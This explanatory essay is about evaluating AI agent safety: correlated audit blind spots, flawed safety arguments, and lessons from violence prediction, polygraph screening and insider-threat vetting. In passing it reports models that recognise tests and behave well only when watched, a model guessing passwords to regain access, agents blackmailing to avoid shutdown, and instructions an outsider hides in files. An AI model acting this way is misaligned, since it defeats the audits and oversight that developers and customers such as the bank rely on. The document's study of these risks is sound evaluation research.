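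### Several tools with the same blind spot

The post on misalignment detectors suggests that a few decent audits could be as good as one very good one, provided they are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much independence matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are unrelated, but in 10% of cases if their failures always coincide, which makes nine of them redundant.

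Real tools will usually fall somewhere in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for the chance that two assessors both miss a fault, where *p* and *q* are their separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

If two audits each miss 20% of faulty agents, both will miss 4% of them when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5 and 20% when ρ is 1. With the earlier base rate and false-positive rate, and false alarms correlated to the same degree, the chance that an agent that passes both audits is faulty is about 0.5%, 1.4% or 2.3%, respectively. The chance after one pass is also about 2.3%, so the second audit doesn't reduce the risk when ρ is 1.

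Adding more tools doesn't help much if they share a weakness. Suppose a tenth of the agents with the habit recognise any kind of test and behave well during it, and each tool independently misses 11% of the rest. Each tool alone then misses 20% of the agents with the habit. Two together miss 11%, ten together miss 10%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 10%. Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in other machines, and call the share of failures that have a common cause the beta factor, which is a half in this example.

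Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to AI auditors that are built on the same model as the system they audit, or share other components with it. They also convert correlation into an effective number of auditors, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. At a correlation of 0.5, this number stays below two however many auditors there are. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. The same formula gives a middle case for the 56 test models. If each behaviour appears in four models, and results for the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the 56 trials are equivalent to about 22 independent trials, and the bound on the miss rate is about 12.5%.

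Using tools with no common parts is an improvement, but it doesn't make them independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are harder, so everyone tends to get them wrong. Similarly, a human auditor and an interpretability tool might both miss a very subtle fault even if they have nothing else in common. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model leaves this out.

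Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances. They compare seven techniques for making models safe, using argument rather than measurement, but their reasoning also applies to tests. Suppose an audit misses 20% of faulty agents. Adding a second audit with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.8 with the first lowers the joint miss rate to 17%. Adding an independent audit that misses half of all faulty agents lowers it to 10%. The correlation is hard to know, because researchers can only measure it by running both audits on the same faulty systems and seeing which ones both miss.

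### When the analysis itself is wrong

All of these calculations could be wrong because someone set up the problem badly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this possibility can matter more than the calculated risk. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the total is:

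P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety case estimates the risk of a disaster at 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious flaw, and that the risk is 10% if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is almost all of the total. The total risk is therefore about a hundred times the safety case's estimate.

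A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate from a statistical model that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also look at the safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

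The safety analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't have to mean that the danger was greater, but nobody knew that in this case until the flaw was found.

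*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of black holes at the collider, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one can be that sure they haven't made a mistake, so such a number can't be anyone's overall estimate of the risk.

Extra uncertainty can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has hardly any room to fall. Ord and colleagues argue that some risks can still be acceptable even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument shrinks the chance that everything is wrong at once. The black-hole analysis took this approach, arguing that black holes would decay, that if they didn't they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and that if they could, evidence from old stars showed they would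 grow too slowly to matter. As with audits, the arguments have to be independent for this to work well.

The argument's weak point is the risk if the analysis is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate well. In the example above, that risk was 10%. If it were 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be only two in a million. So the argument can't show that a risk is high, but anyone who claims a risk of one in a million also has to defend their estimates of how likely the analysis is to be flawed and what the risk is if it is.

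The effect on the bank's decision is much smaller, because its estimate isn't tiny. If the audit is worthless, the risk is still the base rate of 10%. A 10% chance of that raises the risk after a pass from 2.3% to about 3.1%. The argument matters most for claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

### From failures found to failures left

Many evaluations report how many failures they found rather than a simple pass or fail. The forum post *Calibrating alignment evals* says that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the evaluation's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, is 60% than if it is 99%. If there are no false alarms, the true failure rate is 5% at 60% sensitivity and barely above 3% at 99%. That difference is smaller than the post suggests, but at 10% sensitivity the true rate would be 30%.

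In the October preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) defines true alignment as C / (C + U), where C is the number of failures that developers have found and corrected and U is the number still hidden. The developers' own figure is 100%, since they have corrected every failure they know about. If an audit then finds X of the hidden failures, audited alignment is C / (C + X). Canale proves that this is never lower than true alignment, because X can't be larger than U.

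Suppose the developers have corrected 90 failures and the audit finds 8 more, so that audited alignment is 90/98, or 92%. How close this is to true alignment depends on *p*, the probability that the audit detects any given hidden failure. If the developers know *p*, they can estimate the total number of hidden failures as 8/*p*. At a detection rate of 80%, that gives 10 hidden failures and a true alignment of 90%. At 20%, it gives 40 hidden failures and a true alignment of 69%. These estimates can be wrong in either direction, though they become more accurate as the number of hidden failures grows. If the developers don't know *p*, they can say only that true alignment is at most 92%, so it could be 91% or 5%.

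The result assumes that the audit has no false positives. If only two failures were hidden and the audit reported those two plus six false alarms, true alignment would be 98% and the audited figure of 92% would be too low. The audit must also add its findings to the failures already known. If it instead tested a sample of cases and reported the share that went well, its figure could be too low, for example because the sample contained only the hardest cases. The estimate with a known *p* also assumes that the audit finds each failure independently of the others, which shared blind spots would violate. Finally, the formula counts every failure equally, while real failures differ in severity and overlap, as Canale acknowledges.

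The detection rate can also change from one model to the next. Canale notes that if audits get worse at finding failures as models grow, audited alignment can stay level while true alignment falls towards zero. A new model with the same audit score as its predecessor is equally safe only if the audit finds the same share of failures in both. Canale advises measuring the detection rate on planted failures for each size of model. If planted failures are easier to find than natural ones, the measured rate will be too high and the estimate of undetected failures too low.

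## Comparisons with assessing people

If the bank were hiring a human programmer to do the agent's job, it would also have to decide whether they might sabotage the payment software. It would call previous employers and check for a criminal record, and it would know that very few programmers do this. Psychiatrists, parole boards and security services face harder versions of the question when they assess violent offenders or people who handle state secrets. Researchers have followed up some of these judgements to see how often they were right, and several writers on AI safety want to borrow the methods.

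### Three ways to judge whether a person is dangerous

In *unaided clinical judgement*, a psychiatrist or psychologist interviews someone, reads the file and forms an opinion, with no fixed rules about what to consider or how much weight to give it. An *actuarial instrument* replaces the opinion with a score. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, has 12 items, and the total puts an offender in one of nine categories. The estimate for a new offender is the share of past offenders in the same category who went on to commit more violence. In *structured professional judgement*, the assessor must consider a list of risk factors that studies have linked to violence, but then decides how high the risk is without a formula.

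In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinical predictions with statistical ones. In all but one, the statistical method roughly matched or beat the clinicians. Meehl accepted that a clinician sometimes knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning, he will probably stay at home. But Meehl rejected the idea that professionals should adjust a score whenever a case seems special to them. Such decisive facts are rare, and clinicians who are free to look for them will think they have found them too often.

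Clinicians seldom learned when they had wrongly judged someone dangerous, because the people they judged dangerous usually stayed locked up. The US Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Baxstrom v. Herold* created an accidental experiment. It led to 966 patients being released from maximum-security hospitals or moved to less secure institutions, regardless of how dangerous their doctors thought they were. *Risky Business* (2011), a paper on the pressures that affect violence predictions, reports that a follow-up by Steadman and Cocozza found new convictions for only 20% of the patients. Convictions miss unreported violence, and patients who moved to another hospital had fewer opportunities to commit crimes. Even so, most of these patients apparently had not needed maximum security.

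Experts sounded certain anyway. In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, a 1983 Supreme Court death penalty case, a psychiatrist had testified that the defendant was 100% likely to commit future violence. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that psychiatrists predicted violence so badly that judges shouldn't hear such testimony.

*Risky Business* explains why assessors tend to overestimate danger. If a released patient kills someone, the clinician who recommended release may face bad publicity and a lawsuit. A clinician who wrongly recommends confinement faces much less risk, because a court makes the final decision and the mistake rarely comes to light. AI developers mostly have the opposite incentive, because they lose revenue if they wrongly hold back a model, so their errors may not lean towards caution. The paper also describes experts' tendency to favour the side that hired them, which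 is a reason to ask who pays an AI auditor.

Meehl's result favours formulas over hunches, but it doesn't show that any particular formula is good. *Machine learning for violence prediction*, a review by Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues published in July 2026, covered 38 studies of complex statistical models that predict violence. Only three studies tested a model on people from a different place or period. Only eight reported calibration (whether, for example, about 30% of the people with an estimated risk of 30% become violent). The reviewers judged 31 to be at high risk of bias, often because they had too few violent cases for the number of variables. A formula built from too few cases may fit those cases very well but fail on new ones.

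When Anthropic relies on its staff's impressions of Opus 5, it is using something like unaided clinical judgement. A safety case is closer to structured professional judgement, because the people writing it have to deal with a list of hazards before they decide. Nobody has an actuarial instrument for AI agents, which would require a record of what many earlier agents went on to do.

### From a group to one person

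An actuarial estimate for one offender comes from data about other offenders. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that this makes the estimate almost meaningless for the individual. In one of their examples, the fifth category of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, 35% of the 116 people had committed further violence. The 95% confidence interval for the group was 27% to 44%, but they calculated an interval of 3% to 91% for an individual in it.

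They got the second interval by putting a sample size of 1 into the formula for the first. They illustrated this with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 games, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single game, their method gives an interval from 12% to 99%.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the formula is meaningless with a sample size of 1, because the estimate comes from a whole group of people. Hart and colleagues had treated uncertainty about the outcome as uncertainty about its probability. In the card game, for example, the player doesn't know whether he will win the next game, but he knows exactly how likely he is to win, because three-quarters of the cards are not diamonds.

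Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, makes the same point with jars of pennies. Two sisters bet on whether the next penny from a jar comes from the Denver mint. After 111 draws from one jar, the first sister thinks 17 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver. She would be foolish to say she knows nothing about the next penny just because it is a single penny. The second sister has seen the same draws but also knows something about how the contents of the jars changed over the years, so she thinks the chance is higher and would gladly buy the ticket at that price. Each sister has a sensible probability for a single penny, given what she knows.

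Hart and colleagues were right that a group's rate doesn't reveal each member's own tendency. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. A group with a 35% risk could consist of people who each have a 35% risk, or of some who are certain to reoffend and others who are certain not to. A follow-up study can't distinguish these cases, because it records only whether each person reoffends. But someone who knows only that an offender belongs to the group should estimate that offender's risk at 35% in either case. Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use actuarial instruments, but they want Hart and colleagues' argument dropped from the debate.

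Hart, Michie and Cooke stressed in *Authors' reply* (2007) that people use these instruments to make life-and-death decisions about individuals. In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates* (2013), Hart and Cooke tried again with a more standard method, using data on 90 sex offenders. The intervals for individuals overlapped almost completely, even between the low-risk and high-risk groups. Mossman thinks this repeats the original mistake of demanding a prediction of what someone will do, when a court needs a probability to help it decide. The high stakes justify demanding better instruments, but they don't make an estimate of 35% worse than no estimate.

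The critics' statistical argument is stronger, and it also applies to AI. An audit's error rates on other models can support a probability about the bank's agent if the agent resembles those models. Mossman himself warns that an instrument built on one population at one time may not fit people in other circumstances. Similarly, the auditors measured their error rates on many deliberately faulty models, which the bank's agent may not resemble.

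### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

Security agencies have a further problem because almost everyone they screen is innocent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary agency that gives a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The agency can set the test to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the innocent.

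| | Set to catch spies | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Other employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Other employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, the agency has to investigate or dismiss 1,606 people, of whom only eight, about one in 200, are spies. With the second, about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs. The agency can't avoid both problems without a better test. The figures assume that none of the spies has learned to beat the polygraph.

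The polygraph does better when investigators ask about a particular crime. In those cases it separates lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly, according to the National Academies' news release *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). Much of the research on its accuracy comes from such cases, so the results are weaker evidence about a test that asks thousands of people whether they have ever been disloyal. AI auditors should expect a similar difference. A method that helps them explain a known incident may do badly when they search a thousand ordinary agents for an unspecified fault.

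The National Research Council found that the bodily responses a polygraph records are not unique to deception. A truthful person who thinks the examiner already believes them guilty may react much as a liar would. The polygraph's poor validity hasn't settled whether to use it. Six years after the council's report, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding and ending the department's polygraph screening among the options for Congress.

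### Treating an AI model as an employee

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, propose that organisations treat AI as a possible insider threat. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and suggest that the definition works just as well for an AI system. Personnel security applies some protective measures before an organisation trusts someone and others afterwards, and supports both with things like good governance.

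Before trusting a human applicant, an employer may check identity, criminal record, work history, debts and suspicious associates. Martin and Mercer admit that none of these checks applies directly to an AI system, but they offer rough equivalents. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results, could serve as a CV. The training data could stand in for the applicant's associates, since a model trained on corrupt data may carry more risk. Once an organisation trusts a system, it would monitor it for unusual behaviour and perhaps have several models from different vendors check each other's work, as colleagues do.

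The comparison is most useful for the period after hiring. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned against their employer after they joined. An AI agent can also change after a company approves it, because the vendor updates the model, well-meaning staff keep editing its instructions, or an outsider slips in new ones. In *Control & Computer Security* (2025), a public conversation, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly says US clearance investigators may look into an applicant's life back to age 18 and talk to neighbours. Employers still vet people after hiring them, because they know the first judgement may have been wrong.

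*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo by Apollo Research, makes a similar argument, addressed to the US government. AI models now work on classified military networks, but most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and may not cover them. Apollo Research recommends testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if it gets past both. The memo calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, which is fair as a description of the harm, since a leaked secret is equally public whoever leaked it. But methods for catching human leakers may not catch models, and Apollo Research's recommendations look more like software testing than like a background check.

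Other writers use hiring to explain why AI safety is hard to measure. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. The child can set up interviews or a work trial, but has no CVs or references to check. Some applicants truly want to help, some want to please the child in the short term, and some want to steal the company. All three have good reason to behave well in the interview.

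Holden Karnofsky retells this story in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on the blog Cold Takes, and adds four comparisons of his own:

- Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, until investigators exposed his doping more than five years after the last win. A model that behaves well in tests may similarly have become good at hiding what it does.
- King Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing up his kingdom and despised him once they had it. A model may behave well only as long as people are in control.
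- Lab mice are a limited guide to human medicine, and today's models may be a limited guide to more capable ones.
- First contact with extraterrestrials would be hard to prepare for, and so might AI far more capable than people.

The third comparison is out of date. When Karnofsky wrote, few AI systems deceived their supervisors, and he wanted researchers to build some that did, to study them. Apollo Research can now list experiments in which models lied, sabotaged work and blackmailed people, though the worry about the next generation of models remains.

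The first two comparisons don't depend on anything specifically human, because machines can also behave differently under test. Karnofsky also mentions Volkswagen, which programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Regulators could check the cars on the road, but no one can safely give a powerful AI model a real chance to take control to see what it does.

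The story of the heir leaves out the important fact that AI developers also train the applicant, and they reward it for answers much like the ones it gives in the interview. That training could produce an honest employee or one that has only practiced giving good answers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is that AI systems lack a track record. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is based on data from more than 600 offenders whose later conduct researchers could check. An AI model may be on sale for only a few months before the next version replaces it, and there is no comparable record of what agents with access to payment software have done. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body like the UK's AI Security Institute could keep something like criminal records for AI systems. This would help, although the records would include only misconduct that somebody discovered.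 Even for people, Martin and Mercer say, many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, and practitioners still struggle to find valid early signs of trouble. AI developers can therefore get ideas from these practices, but few proven methods.

Vetting also relies on general knowledge about people. Debts matter because people who need money sometimes sell secrets for it. Ten years of honest work count in an applicant's favour because honest people usually stay honest in a new job. Nobody knows which traits go together in an AI model. If a human employee guessed passwords to get back into a service, as an intermediate version of Opus 5 did, a manager would wonder whether their expenses claims were honest too, but it isn't clear what the same behaviour predicts about a model.

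In humans, traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. Researchers could look for similar patterns in AI models without assuming that models resemble people. Martin and Mercer find the concept of an AI personality somewhat dubious, because a model's behaviour depends so much on its instructions. But models differ from one another in consistent ways, and some of these differences might predict misconduct. This actuarial approach would need records that don't yet exist.

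Companies can also run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose that one in 1,000 programmers and one in 1,000 AI models is a saboteur. A company that hires 10,000 programmers will have about ten saboteurs, and their colleagues may catch some of them. A company that runs 10,000 copies of a single model has a 99.9% chance of having no saboteurs and a 0.1% chance of having 10,000. The average is ten in both cases, but if the model is a saboteur, there are no honest copies to report the sabotage. This is an extreme case, because real copies receive different tasks and don't always act alike. Copying also has an advantage: a single audit covers every copy, so the company can spend on that audit what it would otherwise have spent on vetting 10,000 people.

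It is also unclear what counts as the "individual" in the case of AI. A criminal record follows a person from job to job. An AI's record could attach to the weights, to an instance (one running copy with its own task and conversation) or to a persona (the character that a model adopts because of its training or instructions). If an instance plants a flaw after reading instructions that an outsider hid in a file, the instance may be gone when the task ends, while thousands of other customers are still using the same weights. Martin and Mercer suggest that telling some models they are happy, loyal employees might make them more trustworthy. A vetting officer cannot change an applicant this way, and anyone who gained control of the model's instructions could presumably reverse the effect.

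The bank can settle this itself by keeping the record for a specified system, but that record won't necessarily apply to the next version.

Finally, employers rely on deterrence as well as vetting, since most employees know that they could lose their job or go to prison for misconduct. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether an AI system could be held meaningfully accountable, and the deterrence they propose is aimed at outsiders who might try to manipulate a model. Monitoring people discourages misconduct as well as catching it, and a model might also learn to behave well when misconduct is likely to be caught. Karnofsky notes that this could be useful if developers audited models in many real situations. But it would make a model's good behaviour in tests a poor guide to what it does when nobody is checking.

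### What testers can do to a model but not to a person

A parole board sees only once what an offender does after release. AI testers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, and the model won't remember the earlier attempts. They can therefore measure an individual tendency directly, which researchers can't do with the offenders in a 35% group. As with trials of a tool, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. But the result applies only to the situation the testers staged, and if the model recognises the test, it may do so in all 300 runs. Testers can also read and alter a model's internal states, though they understand only part of what they find.

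The bank's auditors are also free to tempt the agent. Kelly says it would be highly unusual for US investigators to pick an employee at random and try to get them to sell classified information. Investigators would first need reasonable suspicion, partly because of concern about entrapment, which means inducing people to do something they weren't otherwise predisposed to do. Employers do send their staff fake phishing emails, but Kelly has never heard of anyone losing their job for falling for one. He points out that an AI model doesn't have constitutional rights. The auditors could offer the agent a bribe, an unlocked system and an absent supervisor in every run for two weeks.

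People object to entrapment partly because it violates rights and partly because it produces weak evidence, and only the objection about rights disappears with AI. Someone who gives in to an elaborate temptation might never have done anything wrong otherwise. Similarly, a model that misbehaves in a contrived scenario may work for years without encountering anything like it. Apollo Research accepts that a model that misbehaves in adversarial tests won't necessarily misbehave in use. The auditors should report how tempting the scenario was and how likely the agent is to encounter something similar at the bank.

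### Whether fairness matters

Besides accuracy, people have a moral reason to want to be judged individually. If a parole board keeps a man in prison because similar men reoffended, he loses his liberty over what other people did. *Risky Business* describes a general rule in US law that dangerousness alone can't justify confining someone, although the Supreme Court has accepted that a pressing public concern may override the rule.

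Refusing to use an AI model doesn't wrong the model unless it has interests that count morally, which is disputed. The bank can reject an agent because other models from the same vendor sabotaged code, even if this one never has. Fairness to people still matters, because a false alarm can cost the vendor a lot of money and a missed fault can harm the bank's customers, who had no say in the decision. These are good reasons to apply consistent standards and to let vendors challenge results, but they don't require anyone to judge each model on its own record.

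So the choice between evidence about this model and evidence about similar models can depend on which is more accurate. A known fault in the bank's agent is like Meehl's broken leg, and should override a good average among similar agents. A good impression after two weeks of working with the agent is much weaker evidence, and shouldn't outweigh a bad record among similar agents.

### Asking a model what it would do

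Psychologists often assess people with questionnaires, but they have to check the answers against behaviour. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people with high scores behave in a more extraverted way. Otherwise it lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the property it is named after. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that many AI safety tests have this problem.

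The tests they criticise describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do, or which action is right, often with a fixed choice of answers. In one example from TrustLLM, a widely cited set of tests, the model is a babysitter who can either keep the child safe or expose the child to a potentially lethal situation or substance. A right answer shows that the model can recognise the safe option, which is easy here.

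Someone who treats the answers as evidence of safety assumes two things. The first is that the answers match what the model does as an agent, when it runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions for pursuing a goal. The second is that the model's behaviour generalises across the real situations it will meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption, which they think researchers have neglected.

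They give two versions of the same situation to show how much can change. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it will. In the realistic version, an agent receives a stream of office messages. One email mentions that a new model will arrive tomorrow, among others about lunch plans, a fire safety policy and gossip about a rival laboratory. Nobody tells the agent what this means for it or offers it two options.

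The agent differs from the model that answered the questionnaire in its inputs, possible actions, continuing interaction with its surroundings and internal processing. It may act through a long series of small steps that each look harmless, and adjust its plan after every result. The scaffold may prompt it to reason and plan, and may store information from earlier work.

Some of the evidence is only indirect. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, so a single answer is a weak basis for a prediction. Scaffolds can also make models much more capable. In one study that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a mathematical puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. That improvement doesn't mean the scaffold made the model more willing to cause harm.

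Studies that compare a model's behaviour in conversation with the behaviour of an agent built on it are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents, even without any trick to get round their training. Kumar and colleagues reported similar results for agents that use a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training based on human feedback, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which agents resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. This result supports the argument about questionnaires only if the same models would have said that they wouldn't use blackmail.

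Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open. Questionnaires could still be useful even if there is a large gap between answers and actions. If every model sounds safer than it is, the safest-sounding one might still be the safest. To find out, researchers could give a questionnaire to many models, observe agents built on them in matching situations, and compare the two rankings. Until someone has done this for a particular questionnaire, the bank should give its agent's answers very little weight.

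The comparison with people can also mislead here. A job applicant who promises never to steal is the same person who later has the keys to the safe. The model that answers a questionnaire may have the same weights as the bank's agent, but it has none of the agent's tools, permissions or surroundings, so the bank would be assessing a different system from the one it uses.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see the same weakness in safety training, much of which rewards a model for good answers to short prompts. Developers can train models inside a scaffold instead, but this costs more and makes the behaviour harder to grade. Even this training may not be enough, because customers can put the model into scaffolds the developer has never seen.

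## Whether behavioural evaluations measure what they claim to

The bank can watch the agent work instead of asking it what it would do. Suppose a testing firm builds 100 imitation jobs, each requiring the agent to change a piece of payment software. A second AI model reads the results and marks each job as clean or suspicious. It marks 98 as clean, and the firm reports a "sabotage safety score" of 98%.

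A test like this is a behavioural evaluation, meaning it judges a model by what it does. The firm named the score, and the bank needs some reason to think the name describes what the test measures. Researchers can check this in at least five ways.

| Property | A study that would test it | A result that would count against the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run it ten times, changing only chance factors and trivial wording | One agent's scores vary as much as the scores of different agents |
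| Agreement between graders | Have several security engineers mark the same jobs separately | They agree little more than chance would produce, or the automated grader disagrees with them |
| Coverage | Compare the jobs with an independent list of ways an agent could harm the bank | No job includes a serious item on the list |
| Construct validity | Score agents whose habits the testers already know | The score follows something else, such as coding skill |
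| Prediction | Record scores before deployment, then check samples of real work closely | Agents with better scores behave no better |

Repeatability is the easiest to check. An agent that does something suspicious in 4% of jobs would still get 98 or more clean marks out of 100 about 23% of the time, even on an unchanged test. Wording can matter far more than luck. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that small changes in a prompt's format could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive, but a firm that has run its test once, with one wording, can't know whether its model is.

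### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Someone also has to decide what counts as suspicious. Developers of mental health chatbots similarly need experts to judge which answers are safe for a person in crisis.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models had given to invented users. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes and discussed their differences. Each then rated every answer alone on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

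The study measures agreement between raters using the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between the raters and from noise. Researchers usually call values below 0.4 poor. Values for the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, with 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. A single psychiatrist's harm score therefore depended only slightly on the answer itself.

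The lowest figure was for the boundaries scale, which rated how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of all answers, and to 96% of those that a more lenient colleague rated 4. In interviews afterwards, the strict rater wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, but neither psychiatrist would defend the average of their scores.

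The harm figures may understate how closely the raters agreed. The strict rater averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales. When most scores are near the end of a scale, there is little real variation to detect, so the correlation can be low even if the raters' scores are usually close. Across the whole study, their average deviation was only about half a point. This doesn't explain the disagreement on the boundaries scale, where the strict and lenient raters' averages were 1.7 points apart. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a 5 on the harm scales means the least harm or the most, which affects how to interpret the psychiatrists' opinion of the answers but not how much they agreed.

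Narrower questions seem to help raters agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians mark 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items. One criterion was whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.147 overall for the psychiatrists. An AI judge using the form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

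The two studies also differ in other ways. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the evaluation, and they gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. More importantly, a checklist can make raters agree without settling which of them was right. If a form requires a chatbot to state that it isn't a professional, the strict and lenient psychiatrists will fail the same answers, but only because whoever wrote the form has already sided with one of them.

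The AI judge's good result also doesn't necessarily hold for other scales. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), AI judges' scores for safety and relevance agreed poorly with human experts' scores (intraclass correlations between 0.12 and 0.28).

### Graders that agree and are wrong

Suppose two graders mark the bank's 100 jobs, and each finds two of them suspicious, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of the jobs, all of them jobs that neither found suspicious. Statisticians therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance, which here brings the result to slightly below zero.

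In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) looked at 55 papers related to evaluating AI agents and found that 26 report no statistic with this correction. To check his coding, he had three AI models from different companies code the same papers. All four coders agreed well on which statistic each paper reports, with an alpha of 0.834. They agreed much less on his broader claim that about 80% of the papers use a wrong or incomplete statistic or none at all. Their estimates ranged from 61% to 84%, and the alpha was 0.549, below the minimum Caban himself recommends. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence for their codes did not appear in the papers. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the percentages don't describe the whole field.

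Adding graders doesn't necessarily help. In one study that Caban cites, two people's agreement with each other was 0.835 on a similar statistic. A single AI judge scored 0.567, and a panel of three scored 0.432. A simple program that searched answers for the expected words scored 0.049, close to what guessing would achieve.

A program that accepts any answer containing the expected word will score the same answer the same way every time. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", it will always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is", because the answer contains "Paris". Measuring how consistently the program scores answers can't reveal this kind of error, so someone has to check whether its rule identifies correct answers.

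The tasks can also be at fault. On one well-known set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. The bank's evaluation has a worse version of this weakness, because an agent that refused every job would never plant a flaw and so would score 100%. In another study, replacing the AI model that played the customer changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points.

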